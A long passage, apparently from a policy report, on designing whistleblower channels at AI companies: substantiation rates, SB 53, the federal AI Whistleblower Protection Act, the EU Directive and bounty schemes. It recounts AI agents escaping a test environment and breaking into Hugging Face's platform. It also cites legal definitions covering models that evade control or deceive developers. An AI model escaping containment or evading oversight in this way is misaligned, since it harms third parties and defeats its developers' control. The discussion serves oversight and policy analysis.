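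Investigators may fail to confirm a report because it is wrong or because nobody can prove it. An employee whose manager threatened her in a private conversation may be telling the truth but have no witness. Other reports are too vague to investigate ("someone in sales is cheating"), and sometimes the investigation is bad. A substantiation rate of 44% therefore doesn't mean that the other 56% of reports are false, even though NAVEX defines unsubstantiated reports as those that prove to be inaccurate.

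It is easy to underestimate the chance that an unconfirmed report is true. In November 2016, employees of the US company MiMedx told corporate officials about channel stuffing, which means shipping customers more goods than they need to book sales early. According to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*, the company denied the allegation and sued two of the employees. A later internal investigation found misconduct, and that the company had to correct its accounts. Until then, a count of MiMedx's confirmed reports would have left this one out.

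A simple formula shows how much this can matter. If investigators never confirm an untrue report, then

substantiation rate = share of reports that are true × share of true reports that investigators can confirm

Two companies can publish the same confirmation rate even if most reports are wrong at one and most are right at the other. Suppose investigators confirm 44% of reports. If they confirm 90% of true reports and no untrue ones, about 49% of the reports are true. If they confirm only half of the true reports and no untrue ones, 88% are true. If they confirm 90% of true reports and 10% of untrue ones, about 43% are true.

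Vague reports also make substantiation rates harder to compare between companies. NAVEX puts cases with too little information in a separate category and leaves them out of the calculation. If a company closes 100 reports, of which 35 are confirmed, 45 are not confirmed and 20 are too vague, NAVEX's method gives a substantiation rate of 35 out of 80, or 44%. A company without the separate category would get 35% from the same reports.

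Substantiation rates vary so much that differences in employees' accuracy can hardly explain the variation. In the middle 80% of NAVEX's organisations, the rate ranges from 8% to 83%. The rate for accounting reports fell from 61% to 46% in a single year, and employees in general are unlikely to have become that much worse at spotting false accounts so quickly. Australia's corporate regulator, which unlike NAVEX does not sell software, also found large differences between companies in substantiation rates and investigation times (ASIC, 2025). Much of the variation probably comes from what companies choose to log, how thoroughly they investigate and how much proof they require.

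*Not just hearsay and rumor*, by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, examined over two million reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on reports from people who had heard about a problem from others than from people who had experienced it. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) puts the likelihood at nearly double. Managers thought that second-hand reporters wanted to help and had checked the information first.

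Second-hand reports may really be more accurate. But if the reporter's apparent motive affects the verdict, the substantiation rate partly measures how reporters come across. A researcher who complains about a test after losing an argument over it could look self-interested, even though she knows more about the flaw than anyone who heard about it second-hand. Reviewers at an AI company would do well to check her claims about the test before considering her motive.

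### How many reports are lies

None of these figures measures how often employees knowingly report something false. NAVEX's categories for closed cases don't include deliberate lies, and ACFE studied only frauds that turned out to be real. Stubben and Welch received neither names nor the text of reports for their 2018 version, so they could not have judged whether a reporter was honest. The median organisation confirmed 44% of allegations, so at most 56% could have been lies, and that limit is too high to be useful.

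The accuracy of a report is also a poor guide to the sender's honesty. An employee who wants to ruin a rival may report a fraud that the rival really committed, and a conscientious employee may misread a spreadsheet and report one that never happened. Investigators need evidence of what the sender knew at the time before they can call a report a lie, and that evidence is hard to get when the sender gave no name and never logged in again.

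The lower confirmation rate for anonymous reports doesn't necessarily mean that more of them are lies. Honest employees who fear their managers have good reason to hide their identity, as liars do, and investigators struggle to question either. Research on second-hand reports offers indirect evidence about reporters' motives. Stubben and Welch (2019), in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, argue that such reports are less likely to be self-serving, and that first-hand reports take more effort to sort. This is consistent with the idea that some people use hotlines to pursue their own disputes. But a self-serving report can still be true, as when an employee reports a real grievance over pay.

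A company could keep its own count of fabricated reports by adding a category for them and using it only when investigators have evidence that the reporter knew the claim was untrue. The count would miss lies that go unproven, but it would still be better than treating every unconfirmed report as suspect. Until companies have such counts, a designer has no good grounds for building a channel around the fear of liars. Honest mistakes and reports that nobody can resolve also take up investigators' time.

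### How far the figures apply to AI companies

The largest category of hotline reports is workplace conduct, which includes harassment, discrimination and disputes over pay. It makes up 48% of all reports in NAVEX's data and more than half at the median organisation. Product quality and safety, the category closest to reports about a dangerous AI model, makes up 0.7%.

An AI company with 5,000 employees and typical reporting habits would get about 80 reports a year and, at that share, only about one product-safety report every two years. Its hotline staff would gain almost no experience with concerns about capability tests, though they would handle many complaints about matters such as rude managers. An AI company may receive many more safety reports than this, since some of its staff joined because they worry about the technology, and OpenAI now invites all employees to flag suspected misalignment.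 The NAVEX figures can't be used to estimate how many more.

The 44% is also a poor estimate of the base rate of serious problems. A confirmed report that a manager shouted at someone counts as substantiated, but it would be a false alarm on a safety channel. If 0.7% of reports concern product quality or safety and investigators confirm 69% of those, roughly one report in 200 is a confirmed quality or safety problem, and many of those problems will be minor. The rate in the earlier example, four serious reports in 200, may be about right for a channel that takes only safety concerns, but it would be too high for a general hotline.

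The difference between types of report probably applies best to AI companies. Investigators can use logs to determine whether testers skipped a promised test, much as they do with a data leak. If an employee says that an executive hid a bad result to protect a launch, investigators have to prove a motive, and the low substantiation rate for retaliation reports suggests that they will often fail. An AI company should therefore expect substantiation rates to differ between types of safety report and, if it publishes the rates, publish them separately.

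Some safety reports have no counterpart in the hotline data. For example, an engineer might warn that the company's next model will be able to deceive the people who supervise it. No investigator can confirm this before the model exists. If the company records the warning as unsubstantiated, the channel's substantiation rate falls, even though the channel may have worked perfectly. NAVEX calls a high substantiation rate a generally positive sign, so a compliance team that wants a good rate can easily raise it by discouraging forecasts and encouraging reports that are easier to confirm, such as complaints about expense claims.

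Reviewers can avoid much of this by dividing a forecast into parts. In the weak test case, the researcher says that the testers gave the model too few attempts at each task, and reviewers can check the number in the logs. She also says that the model would do better with more attempts and better tools, which testers can check in a few days. She believes that an amateur could then use the model to build a biological weapon, and two competent reviewers may never agree about that. The company can record a finding on each of the first two claims. For the third, it can record the disagreement and the names of the people who must decide whether to release the model anyway. The substantiation rate should include only the claims that someone could check.

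## Deciding who may report and what counts as a reportable danger

If a disclosure channel accepts reports only from certain staff, or only about certain dangers, most people outside those limits will not report their concerns. Reviewers will have fewer false alarms to deal with, but the company will miss any danger that only those people had noticed.

The invented company receives 200 reports a year, four of them serious. If it opened its channel only to safety staff, who write 60 of the reports, including three of the serious ones, the share of reports that are serious would rise from 2% to 5%. At the original triage standard, the work would fall from 1,792 hours to 624, but the company would miss 1.3 serious reports a year instead of 0.4. The restriction would be a bad bargain because it would save $584,000 in staff time but miss an additional 0.9 serious reports on average, when catching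 one is worth about $25 million.

Limiting the channel to safety staff looks better in the overloaded year, with 400 reports. If safety staff write 120 of them, again including three serious ones, the team needs 1,104 hours and misses 1.3 serious reports. Opening the channel to everyone and raising the bar at triage takes 1,681 hours and misses 1.2. On these figures, the limited channel catches more serious reports than the open channel with a higher bar only if safety staff write more than about 78% of them, and nobody knows that share for a real AI company. When the options are this close, the open channel is safer because reviewers can return to a report they dismissed, which is impossible if the report was never written.

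Lawmakers have had to decide who may report, what kind of problem counts, how much harm it must threaten and how sure the reporter must be. These decisions determine which reports an employer may not punish. A company can set wider limits for its own channel, but employees will hesitate to make reports they could legally be fired for.

### Who may report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its special protection for warnings about catastrophic risks applies only to "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53.

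It is unclear who counts as a covered employee under SB 53. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, sets out a broad and a narrow reading. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it leads to injury or loss of property. On the broad reading, anyone who works on information security is responsible for such a risk and is therefore covered. On the narrow reading, the definition might include only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide between them, and until it does, an employee can't find out whether she is covered without risking her job.

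The company could remove some of this doubt by sending individual notices, which would let people know whether it considers them covered. Under the text of section 1107.1 that FindLaw publishes, it must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a workplace notice or in writing every year.

LawAI sees one advantage in this limit, because the people responsible for handling these incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. This is plausible, since a salesperson who overhears that a model "escaped" might unknowingly report a planned exercise. But a job title is only a rough guide to what someone knows. The engineer who maintains the test machines may know more about a weak test than a policy specialist on the safety team. Reviewers could ask all reporters how they learned of the problem, which would help sort the reports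 without turning anyone away.

Limiting who may report also weakens anonymity. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially if they let only some employees use the channel.

SB 53 leaves out contractors, although AI companies often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees. New York's general whistleblower law covers independent contractors. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide.

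Even that bill leaves out some people who test models. It defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, but outside evaluators often test a company's model under an unpaid partnership. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, point out that such an evaluator might discover the company had published only selected results. They want the bill to protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with the company.

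The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act suggests that a narrow definition of an employee can exclude a large share of the people who come forward. Two senators who had written the act's whistleblower provision complained that the Labor Department's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of the complainants worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, and the department read the law as covering only the parent company's staff. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the law also protected contractors' employees. These cases were complaints about retaliation, and nobody knows how many of the dismissed ones had merit.

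The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers more people: employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and people who work for contractors and suppliers, provided they learned of the problem through their work. Most outside evaluators would probably qualify. The fraud examiners' survey described earlier supports including such people, since 45% of the tips that uncovered frauds came from someone other than an employee. OpenAI likewise learned from an outside company, Hugging Face, that its agents had attacked that company's platform.

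### What kind of problem counts

Reviewers can check whether a company broke the law more easily than they can check a prediction, and SB 53 created several new legal duties for developers. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and avoid materially false statements about those risks. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe the company has broken one of these rules now has protection for reporting it.

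An investigator can settle some of these reports in minutes, for example by checking whether the company filed an incident report. LawAI also notes that the rule gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed one, so that nobody wrongly reports a failure to file. Companies could prevent these false alarms with an email to staff.

SB 53 also makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its own published safety commitments. If a developer's published safety framework promises that a second team will repeat every dangerous-capability test, and no second team does, any employee can report this and an outsider can confirm it. But the developer writes the framework, so a developer that wants few reports has a reason to make vague promises, such as "appropriate testing", that give employees very little to report.

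Covered employees can also report a danger that breaks no rule if it is "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The federal bill would protect reports of any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, however small the likely harm.

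Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about failing to respond, which they call unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The first objection is slightly overstated, because the bill protects reports of conduct the employee "reasonably believes" to be a violation. She would need a reasonable belief on both points, but not proof.

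Timing seems a more serious problem. The first employee to notice a danger can't report a failed response, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond. On a literal reading, the bill might protect her second warning but not her first. The wording would usefully discourage reports to the government about problems the company is already fixing. But a regulator could achieve much the same by asking each reporter what the company has done so far, without removing anyone's protection.

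The bill also doesn't cover breaches of state law. A researcher who reported that her employer had violated SB 53 would have federal protection only if the same facts also revealed a substantial and specific danger or a breach of federal law. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover state AI laws, because states have been passing AI laws faster than Congress has.

The EU Directive protects reports of actual or very likely breaches of certain EU laws, but not reports of dangers that involve no such breach. Since 2 August 2026, those laws have included the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee can therefore often report a neglected danger as a breach.

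### How much harm the danger must threaten

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* reproduces SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a foundation model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do at least one of the following in that incident:

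- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

LawAI doubts that employees can tell whether a new kind of risk meets this threshold, and worries that the uncertainty will keep them quiet. The threshold excludes a risk of 49 deaths, a model that could kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, and a cyberattack of any size that a human directs. According to LawAI, no other whistleblower law has a threshold of more than 50 deaths, and New York's law covers significant harm to even one person.

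The threshold is also an odd way to select the most important reports, because it is based on the size of the possible harm and takes little account of its probability. A one-in-twenty chance of a $2 billion loss could qualify, but a certain loss of $900 million could not, even though the expected loss is $100 million in the first case and nine times that in the second.

Setting a high threshold for harm doesn't remove many false alarms, because the severity of an alleged danger has no bearing on whether the report is right. Someone with a far-fetched theory about human extinction can claim to meet the threshold, while a careful engineer who has documented a flaw that could cause $100 million in damage can't. The engineer may be tempted to exaggerate, which would make her report harder to check.

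The federal bill and New York's law instead use the standard of a "substantial and specific" danger. Congress adopted it decades ago for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a danger to be catastrophic. For triage, "specific" is probably the more useful half of the standard because it encourages the reporter to describe what could go wrong and how. That description gives an investigator something to examine, which an estimate of the number of deaths usually doesn't.

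### How sure the reporter must be

SB 53 sets two standards of belief for employees who report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, which a covered employee may use if she "believes in good faith" that her information points to a danger or violation. This requires only that her belief be honest. To be protected against retaliation, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" it, which also requires that the facts she knew could support her belief.

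SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous reporting channel if they honestly believe there is a danger, but its retaliation rule protects them only if they had reasonable cause for that belief, a mismatch that LawAI identified. Suppose a new member of the safety team misreads a network diagram and reports anonymously that the test machines are connected to the internet. His manager works out who sent the report and takes him off the project. If a court decides that his belief was honest but lacked reasonable cause, because the diagram was clearly labelled, he has no claim under the retaliation rule. The mismatch matters most for junior staff and people who see only part of a system, since they are more likely to make honest mistakes that look careless afterwards.

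LawAI considers reasonable cause on its own a standard favorable to whistleblowers. But under SB 53, a covered employee who warns of a danger that breaks no rule must also have reasonable cause to believe that the underlying risk is large enough to count as catastrophic. She may have strong evidence of a flaw but little evidence of how many people it could hurt.

The federal bill and New York's law require a reasonable belief. The EU Directive requires reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when reported and concerned a breach the Directive covers. The reporter's motives are irrelevant under the Directive.

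A strict standard of belief makes the employee do part of the triage. She usually has less information than the reviewers and far more to lose if she is wrong, so she is likely to demand more evidence than they would. A company that wants to hear early, half-formed concerns could therefore require only good faith, both to use its channel and to be covered by its own promise not to retaliate.

### Where the federal bills stand

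U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. The bill was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it in August 2026.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also introduced what Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Filing an amendment achieves little by itself. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists dozens of amendments to the same bill as lying on the table, meaning submitted but not yet taken up. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill passed by the full House with a Senate committee's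 version. Congress had apparently not settled the final text, so employees could not yet rely on the amendment.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, could change the scope of reporting. It includes whistleblower protections for employees, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would also restrict state rules for three years. Depending on the final wording, this restriction could weaken the protections in SB 53.

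*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident to the government. The official in charge would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's. This would avoid a large number of mandatory reviews, but an important warning could go unread. As of late August, the bill was still awaiting amendment and a vote in committee, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). One congressman wanted to add rules on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face incident.

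### An employee who foresees the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which its agents escaped from the test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that US law does not broadly require developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Before the break-in, an employee's report might therefore have been the only way for a public authority to learn of the danger.

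Suppose an engineer who maintains the test environment at OpenAI had seen the risk a month before the incident. She could not have known about the vulnerability, which was still undiscovered, but she noticed that a single piece of software separated the agents from the internet, that the agents were very good at finding software flaws, and that nobody was watching the outgoing traffic. She told her manager, who replied that the evaluation would last only a week.

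Under SB 53 she is probably a covered employee, at least on the broad reading, because preventing an escape is part of managing the risk of losing control of a model. A model evading its developer's control is also the kind of danger the definition covers. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that one escape could seriously injure or kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is difficult to show because she can't say which systems the agents would reach. She could argue that agents able to break out of OpenAI's environment could also break into a hospital or a payment network. OpenAI could call that speculation, and it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

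If she met the standard, she could report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. SB 53 does not explicitly protect her if she goes to the press.

She would have a stronger case if OpenAI had broken its own framework. California requires a company of its size to publish a framework describing how it assesses the risk that its technology could escape human control. If OpenAI had promised there to monitor its test environments and was not doing so, she could report a violation of law without having to estimate how many people might die. Any other employee in California could also report the violation to any government or law enforcement agency. If the framework contained no such promise, an employee outside the covered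 group would probably have no protection for warning the state.

Waiting until after the break-in might not have helped. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in does not clearly match any of them. Two require harm to people or unauthorised access to the model's weights. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which again raises the question of size. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report the incident within 15 days, in which case its employees would have no breach of that duty to report.

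An employee or contractor in New York would have a simpler case. He would need a reasonable belief that the test environment posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. He could show how the agents might get out, but he might have trouble showing that the danger was "specific" because he could not say who would be harmed. He would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, though the law makes exceptions, including for imminent and serious dangers.

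The Directive did not yet apply to the AI Act in June 2026, so an employee in Dublin who gave a warning then would have needed to rely on another EU law, such as the rules on network security. The Directive now applies, but the same report might fall outside the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The employee could still be protected if he had reasonable grounds to think that the exemption did not apply. He could report to the company, a national authority or the EU AI Office, and he could go public if the danger was imminent or manifest.

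If Congress had already passed the federal bill, the law would probably have protected both the engineer in San Francisco and a contractor doing the same job. She could have gone to a regulator, the Attorney General, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Her manager's reply would have helped her, since it gave her a reason to believe the company had failed to respond appropriately, though OpenAI might have argued that limiting the evaluation to a week was a response.

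| Who gives the warning | Protection for reporting the danger alone | Protection for reporting a breach | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered employee in California | Only if the risk is catastrophic | Yes | State Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues who can investigate |
| Other employee in California | No | Yes | Government and law enforcement agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
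| Contractor in California | No | Probably not | None, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee |
| Employee or contractor in New York | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes | A supervisor, then usually any public body |
| Employee or contractor in the EU, since August 2026 | No | Yes, if the AI Act covers the testing | The company, national authorities, the EU AI Office, sometimes the public |
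| Employee or contractor anywhere in the US, under the federal bill | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Yes, for federal law | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

An unpaid outside evaluator who noticed the same flaw would have no protection under SB 53 or the federal bill. In the EU she might have some, if her organisation counted as a contractor or supplier.

### Setting the scope of a company's own channel

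A company does not have to copy these limits. It could accept reports from anyone it has given access to its systems, including contractors and unpaid evaluators, and promise not to punish any of them for an honest report. It could accept reports of dangers as well as breaches, and set no minimum number of deaths. The form could ask how large the harm might be so that reviewers can assign a severity class, but reporters who don't know should be able to leave the answer blank.

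If the channel then receives too many reports, the company should first remove subjects that others can handle better. Workplace conduct makes up 48% of the reports in the hotline data described earlier, and the human resources department can handle most of those. Disagreements about whether the company should build advanced AI at all could go to a named executive or board member who has to answer them. The channel would lose few safety warnings this way, as long as whoever receives these reports passes on any that also reveal a danger. Excluding a group of people is riskier, because the company can't know in advance what they will see.

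## Deciding whether to pay for reports

Even a channel that is open to everyone will receive few reports if people stand to lose too much by reporting. A company or public authority can respond by offering a bounty, which is money paid to a reporter whose information leads to a defined result, usually a share of the penalty collected. A bounty may persuade people to report real problems they have been keeping quiet about, but it may also attract people who know of no problem and report on the chance of being paid.

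Someone who thought only about money would report when

q × B > K

where q is the chance of receiving the bounty, B is its size and K is what reporting costs the person. Suppose a researcher at an AI lab thinks that reporting carries a 20% risk of losing equity worth $2 million. K is then $400,000, and if she has a one-in-ten chance of an award, she would want more than $4 million. Somebody who can have a chatbot write a claim in ten minutes might put K at $10, and for that person a $1,000 bounty is worth a try at any chance above 1%. Small bounties therefore mostly attract people with little to lose. Many people also report out of duty or anger, so the formula is better at showing whom a bounty adds than at predicting who reports.

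### How the SEC pays

The SEC pays people whose information leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in sanctions. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the information must be original, and the person must offer it before the agency asks. One whistleblower that year helped staff understand complicated transactions and was granted an award, but received no money because the SEC had not collected any.

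The SEC raises a whistleblower's award percentage if her information was important, she kept helping investigators or she used her company's internal channel first. It lowers the percentage if she waited too long to report or took part in the wrongdoing. In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC cut eight awards for delay and four because the whistleblower had joined in the misconduct or profited from it.

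Nearly all of this filtering happens after the tip has arrived. The SEC granted awards to 48 people in fiscal 2025 and denied them to 275. Many of those denied may have told the truth, since the SEC also refuses people whose accurate information played no part in the case. It can permanently bar anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people that year. But this rule applies only to award claims, so it does little for the staff who read about 27,000 tips a year.

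### How a False Claims Act suit works

Under the False Claims Act, lawyers do much of the filtering before the government sees a case. The reporter usually brings the case, called a qui tam suit, through a lawyer who earns a fee only if it succeeds. Lawyers may lose years of work on a hopeless case, so they have good reason to question the reporter closely and turn weak cases away. They also have reason to turn away true reports that would recover little money.

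The court keeps the complaint secret while the Justice Department investigates, often for years. The department can then join the suit or leave the reporter to pursue it alone. The reporter receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joins and 25% to 30% if it declines, according to SEC Whistleblower Advocates' *DiCello Levitt Expands Whistleblower Practice With Preeminent SEC Whistleblower Team*. The law triples the government's damages, so these shares can be very large.

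By common estimates, the government joins about one whistleblower suit in four or five. It usually wins those, while defendants usually win the rest. HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats, Part 2* (2021) found that 76% of the whistleblower suits resolved in fiscal 2010 ended without any payment by the defendant, compared with 61% in the first half of fiscal 2020. Some of those suits surely made true allegations that could not be proved, so the figures put a rough upper limit on false alarms among suits that had already passed a lawyer's review. The government can also ask a court to dismiss a weak suit, but Li observes in *Government Control over Qui Tam Suits and Separation of Powers* that it rarely does.

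Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Whistleblower suits, including those filed in earlier years, accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's settlements and judgments, but some of that money is uncertain. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by TAF Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers, attributes $2.29 billion to suits that the government had declined to join. Most of that came from two judgments that the defendants have appealed. Whistleblowers received about $330 million in the year, or 6% of the $5.3 billion.

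Much of the recent growth in suits has come from outsiders. LexBlog's *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Addresses Rising Number of FCA Qui Tam Cases* (2026) reports that "data miners", who search public records for suspicious patterns, have filed more than 45% of suits since fiscal 2024. If the total includes the roughly 780 suits filed in the first seven months of fiscal 2026, everyone else filed at most about 650 a year. The Justice Department has found that suits based on data alone succeed less often.

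The lawyer's review evidently filters less well when a claim takes little effort to produce. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, quotes a defence lawyer who now sees 10 to 20 pages with citations where a paragraph would once have been enough, and who attributes the change to AI. Other lawyers told Bantz that such complaints take longer to answer and that prosecutors are struggling with the volume. Most of these lawyers represent accused companies, but the Justice Department's response suggests that they are at least partly right. In April 2026 the department invited data miners to explain their methods, and its *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* promises priority to those who can show rigour, which in effect ranks the people who report before anyone reads their reports.

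### Whether bounties bring in more warnings

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees in health care can often sue under the False Claims Act for a share of the money recovered, because the government pays many of the bills. They exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% in industries where such suits are rarely possible.

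Bounties probably explain part of that difference. But hospitals also employ many nurses and billing clerks who can see a false invoice, so they might have more employee whistleblowers even without a reward. The study also covers only frauds that somebody discovered.

*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer to showing whether higher payments cause more reporting. US appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, so a suit is more promising in some regions than in others. Whistleblowers filed more suits where rulings raised the payment they could expect.

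Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of payment. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had participants play employees whose manager could harm the public by breaking the law. Financial rewards made participants considerably more likely to report and did little to displace their other motives. The prospect of being judged by others encouraged reporting when the public could see the harm, but discouraged it when the public was less aware of it. This matters for AI because a weak capability test causes no harm that the public can see. A researcher who delays a launch by reporting one may face more disapproval than thanks, and a reward would then have more disapproval to offset.

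A small reward may be worse than none, however. In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules, and found that a low payment can deter people who would otherwise have reported because they thought it was right. Safety-minded AI staff might well feel insulted by a $500 voucher for a warning about biological weapons.

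These studies all found that substantial payments produce more reports. However, none of them covered dangers that arise without anyone breaking a rule, and participants in the laboratory experiments risked a few dollars rather than a career.

### Whether the extra warnings are worse

More reports help only if enough of them are right. Dyck and colleagues tested whether health care, where whistleblowers can earn bounties, had a higher proportion of frivolous suits, and found no evidence that it did. But their sample came from shareholder lawsuits, so it can't show how many baseless tips reached a regulator and went no further.

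Dey and colleagues found that when whistleblowers could expect larger payments, the government investigated their suits for longer, and joined and settled a larger share of them. Those shares should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted people filing weak claims in the hope of a payout. Longer investigations may mean that the cases were more substantial, but they also take up staff time.

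Both results come from a system in which a lawyer had to risk unpaid work on each case, and both predate AI-written complaints. They are good evidence that bounties can work when a claim takes a lot of work to make. The data miners' lower success rate suggests that the quality of claims can fall when they take little work.

### The British regulators' objections

In a 2014 note to Parliament called *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervise British finance, advised against paying whistleblowers. They saw no empirical evidence that incentives increased the number or quality of disclosures. They expected a scheme to be complex and costly to run, and to benefit only the few people whose information led to a fine. They also worried that it would encourage malicious reports, tempt people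 to entrap colleagues, make witnesses less credible in court and draw reports away from companies' internal channels.

Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) answered these points in *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*. They cited the study by Dyck and colleagues, which had appeared four years before the note. They argued that false reports rarely pay when the reward depends on a successful case and lying to the authorities is a crime. They pointed out that most employees who won SEC awards had first raised the problem inside their company, and that penalties on wrongdoers cover the cost of the awards.

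The reply is clearly stronger on the evidence about numbers. It is also convincing about deliberate lies, because a liar would have to fool investigators for years to collect anything. But paying only for successful reports does little to deter someone who honestly overestimates their case, or someone who sends in 50 guesses because one might be right. And although most award winners had gone to their employer first, that doesn't show how many people who won nothing skipped that step.

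The regulators were right that bounties reach few people, and that objection is more serious for AI than it was for finance. A bank employee who sees serious fraud has at least some chance of a bounty because a fine may follow, but an AI researcher who sees a weak safety test may have no chance of one.

Official opinion in Britain has shifted since then, and the tax authority now runs its own reward scheme. Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, also cites a 2024 report in which the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded that rewards increase the volume of credible information. Sadoudi was an intern at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so her summary may be favourable.

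### What curl learned about cheap claims

Software bug bounties show what can happen when anyone can file a claim with almost no effort or expense. Volunteers and a few paid developers maintain curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. The scheme worked well for years, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, who has written about it in blog posts including *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se). It produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 each, and more than 15% of reports turned out to be real.

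In 2025 that share fell below 5%, as people submitted AI-written reports that nobody had checked. Even with a 5% chance of success, a report was worth about $57 on average, which is good pay for a few minutes' work. The curl team spent far longer showing that a plausible report was wrong. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, the team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people soon stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

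The curl team ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, and reports dropped sharply in the following weeks. The team had also moved to another reporting platform, so Stenberg could not tell how much of the drop was due to ending payments. When the old platform reopened in March, still without payment, reports came back in even greater numbers, but most were now good. Stenberg's summary in *High-Quality Chaos* puts the confirmed share back at 15% to 16%. Nearly every report still showed signs of AI. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, about twice the 2025 rate.

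AI models improved during the same months, and other projects also received many more good AI-assisted reports, so we can't conclude that removing the bounty fixed the quality of curl's reports. The bounty alone didn't cause the earlier flood either, since other projects that paid, such as Ruby and Rails, had seen no comparable rise. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation but admitted that he didn't know why the problem was worse at curl.

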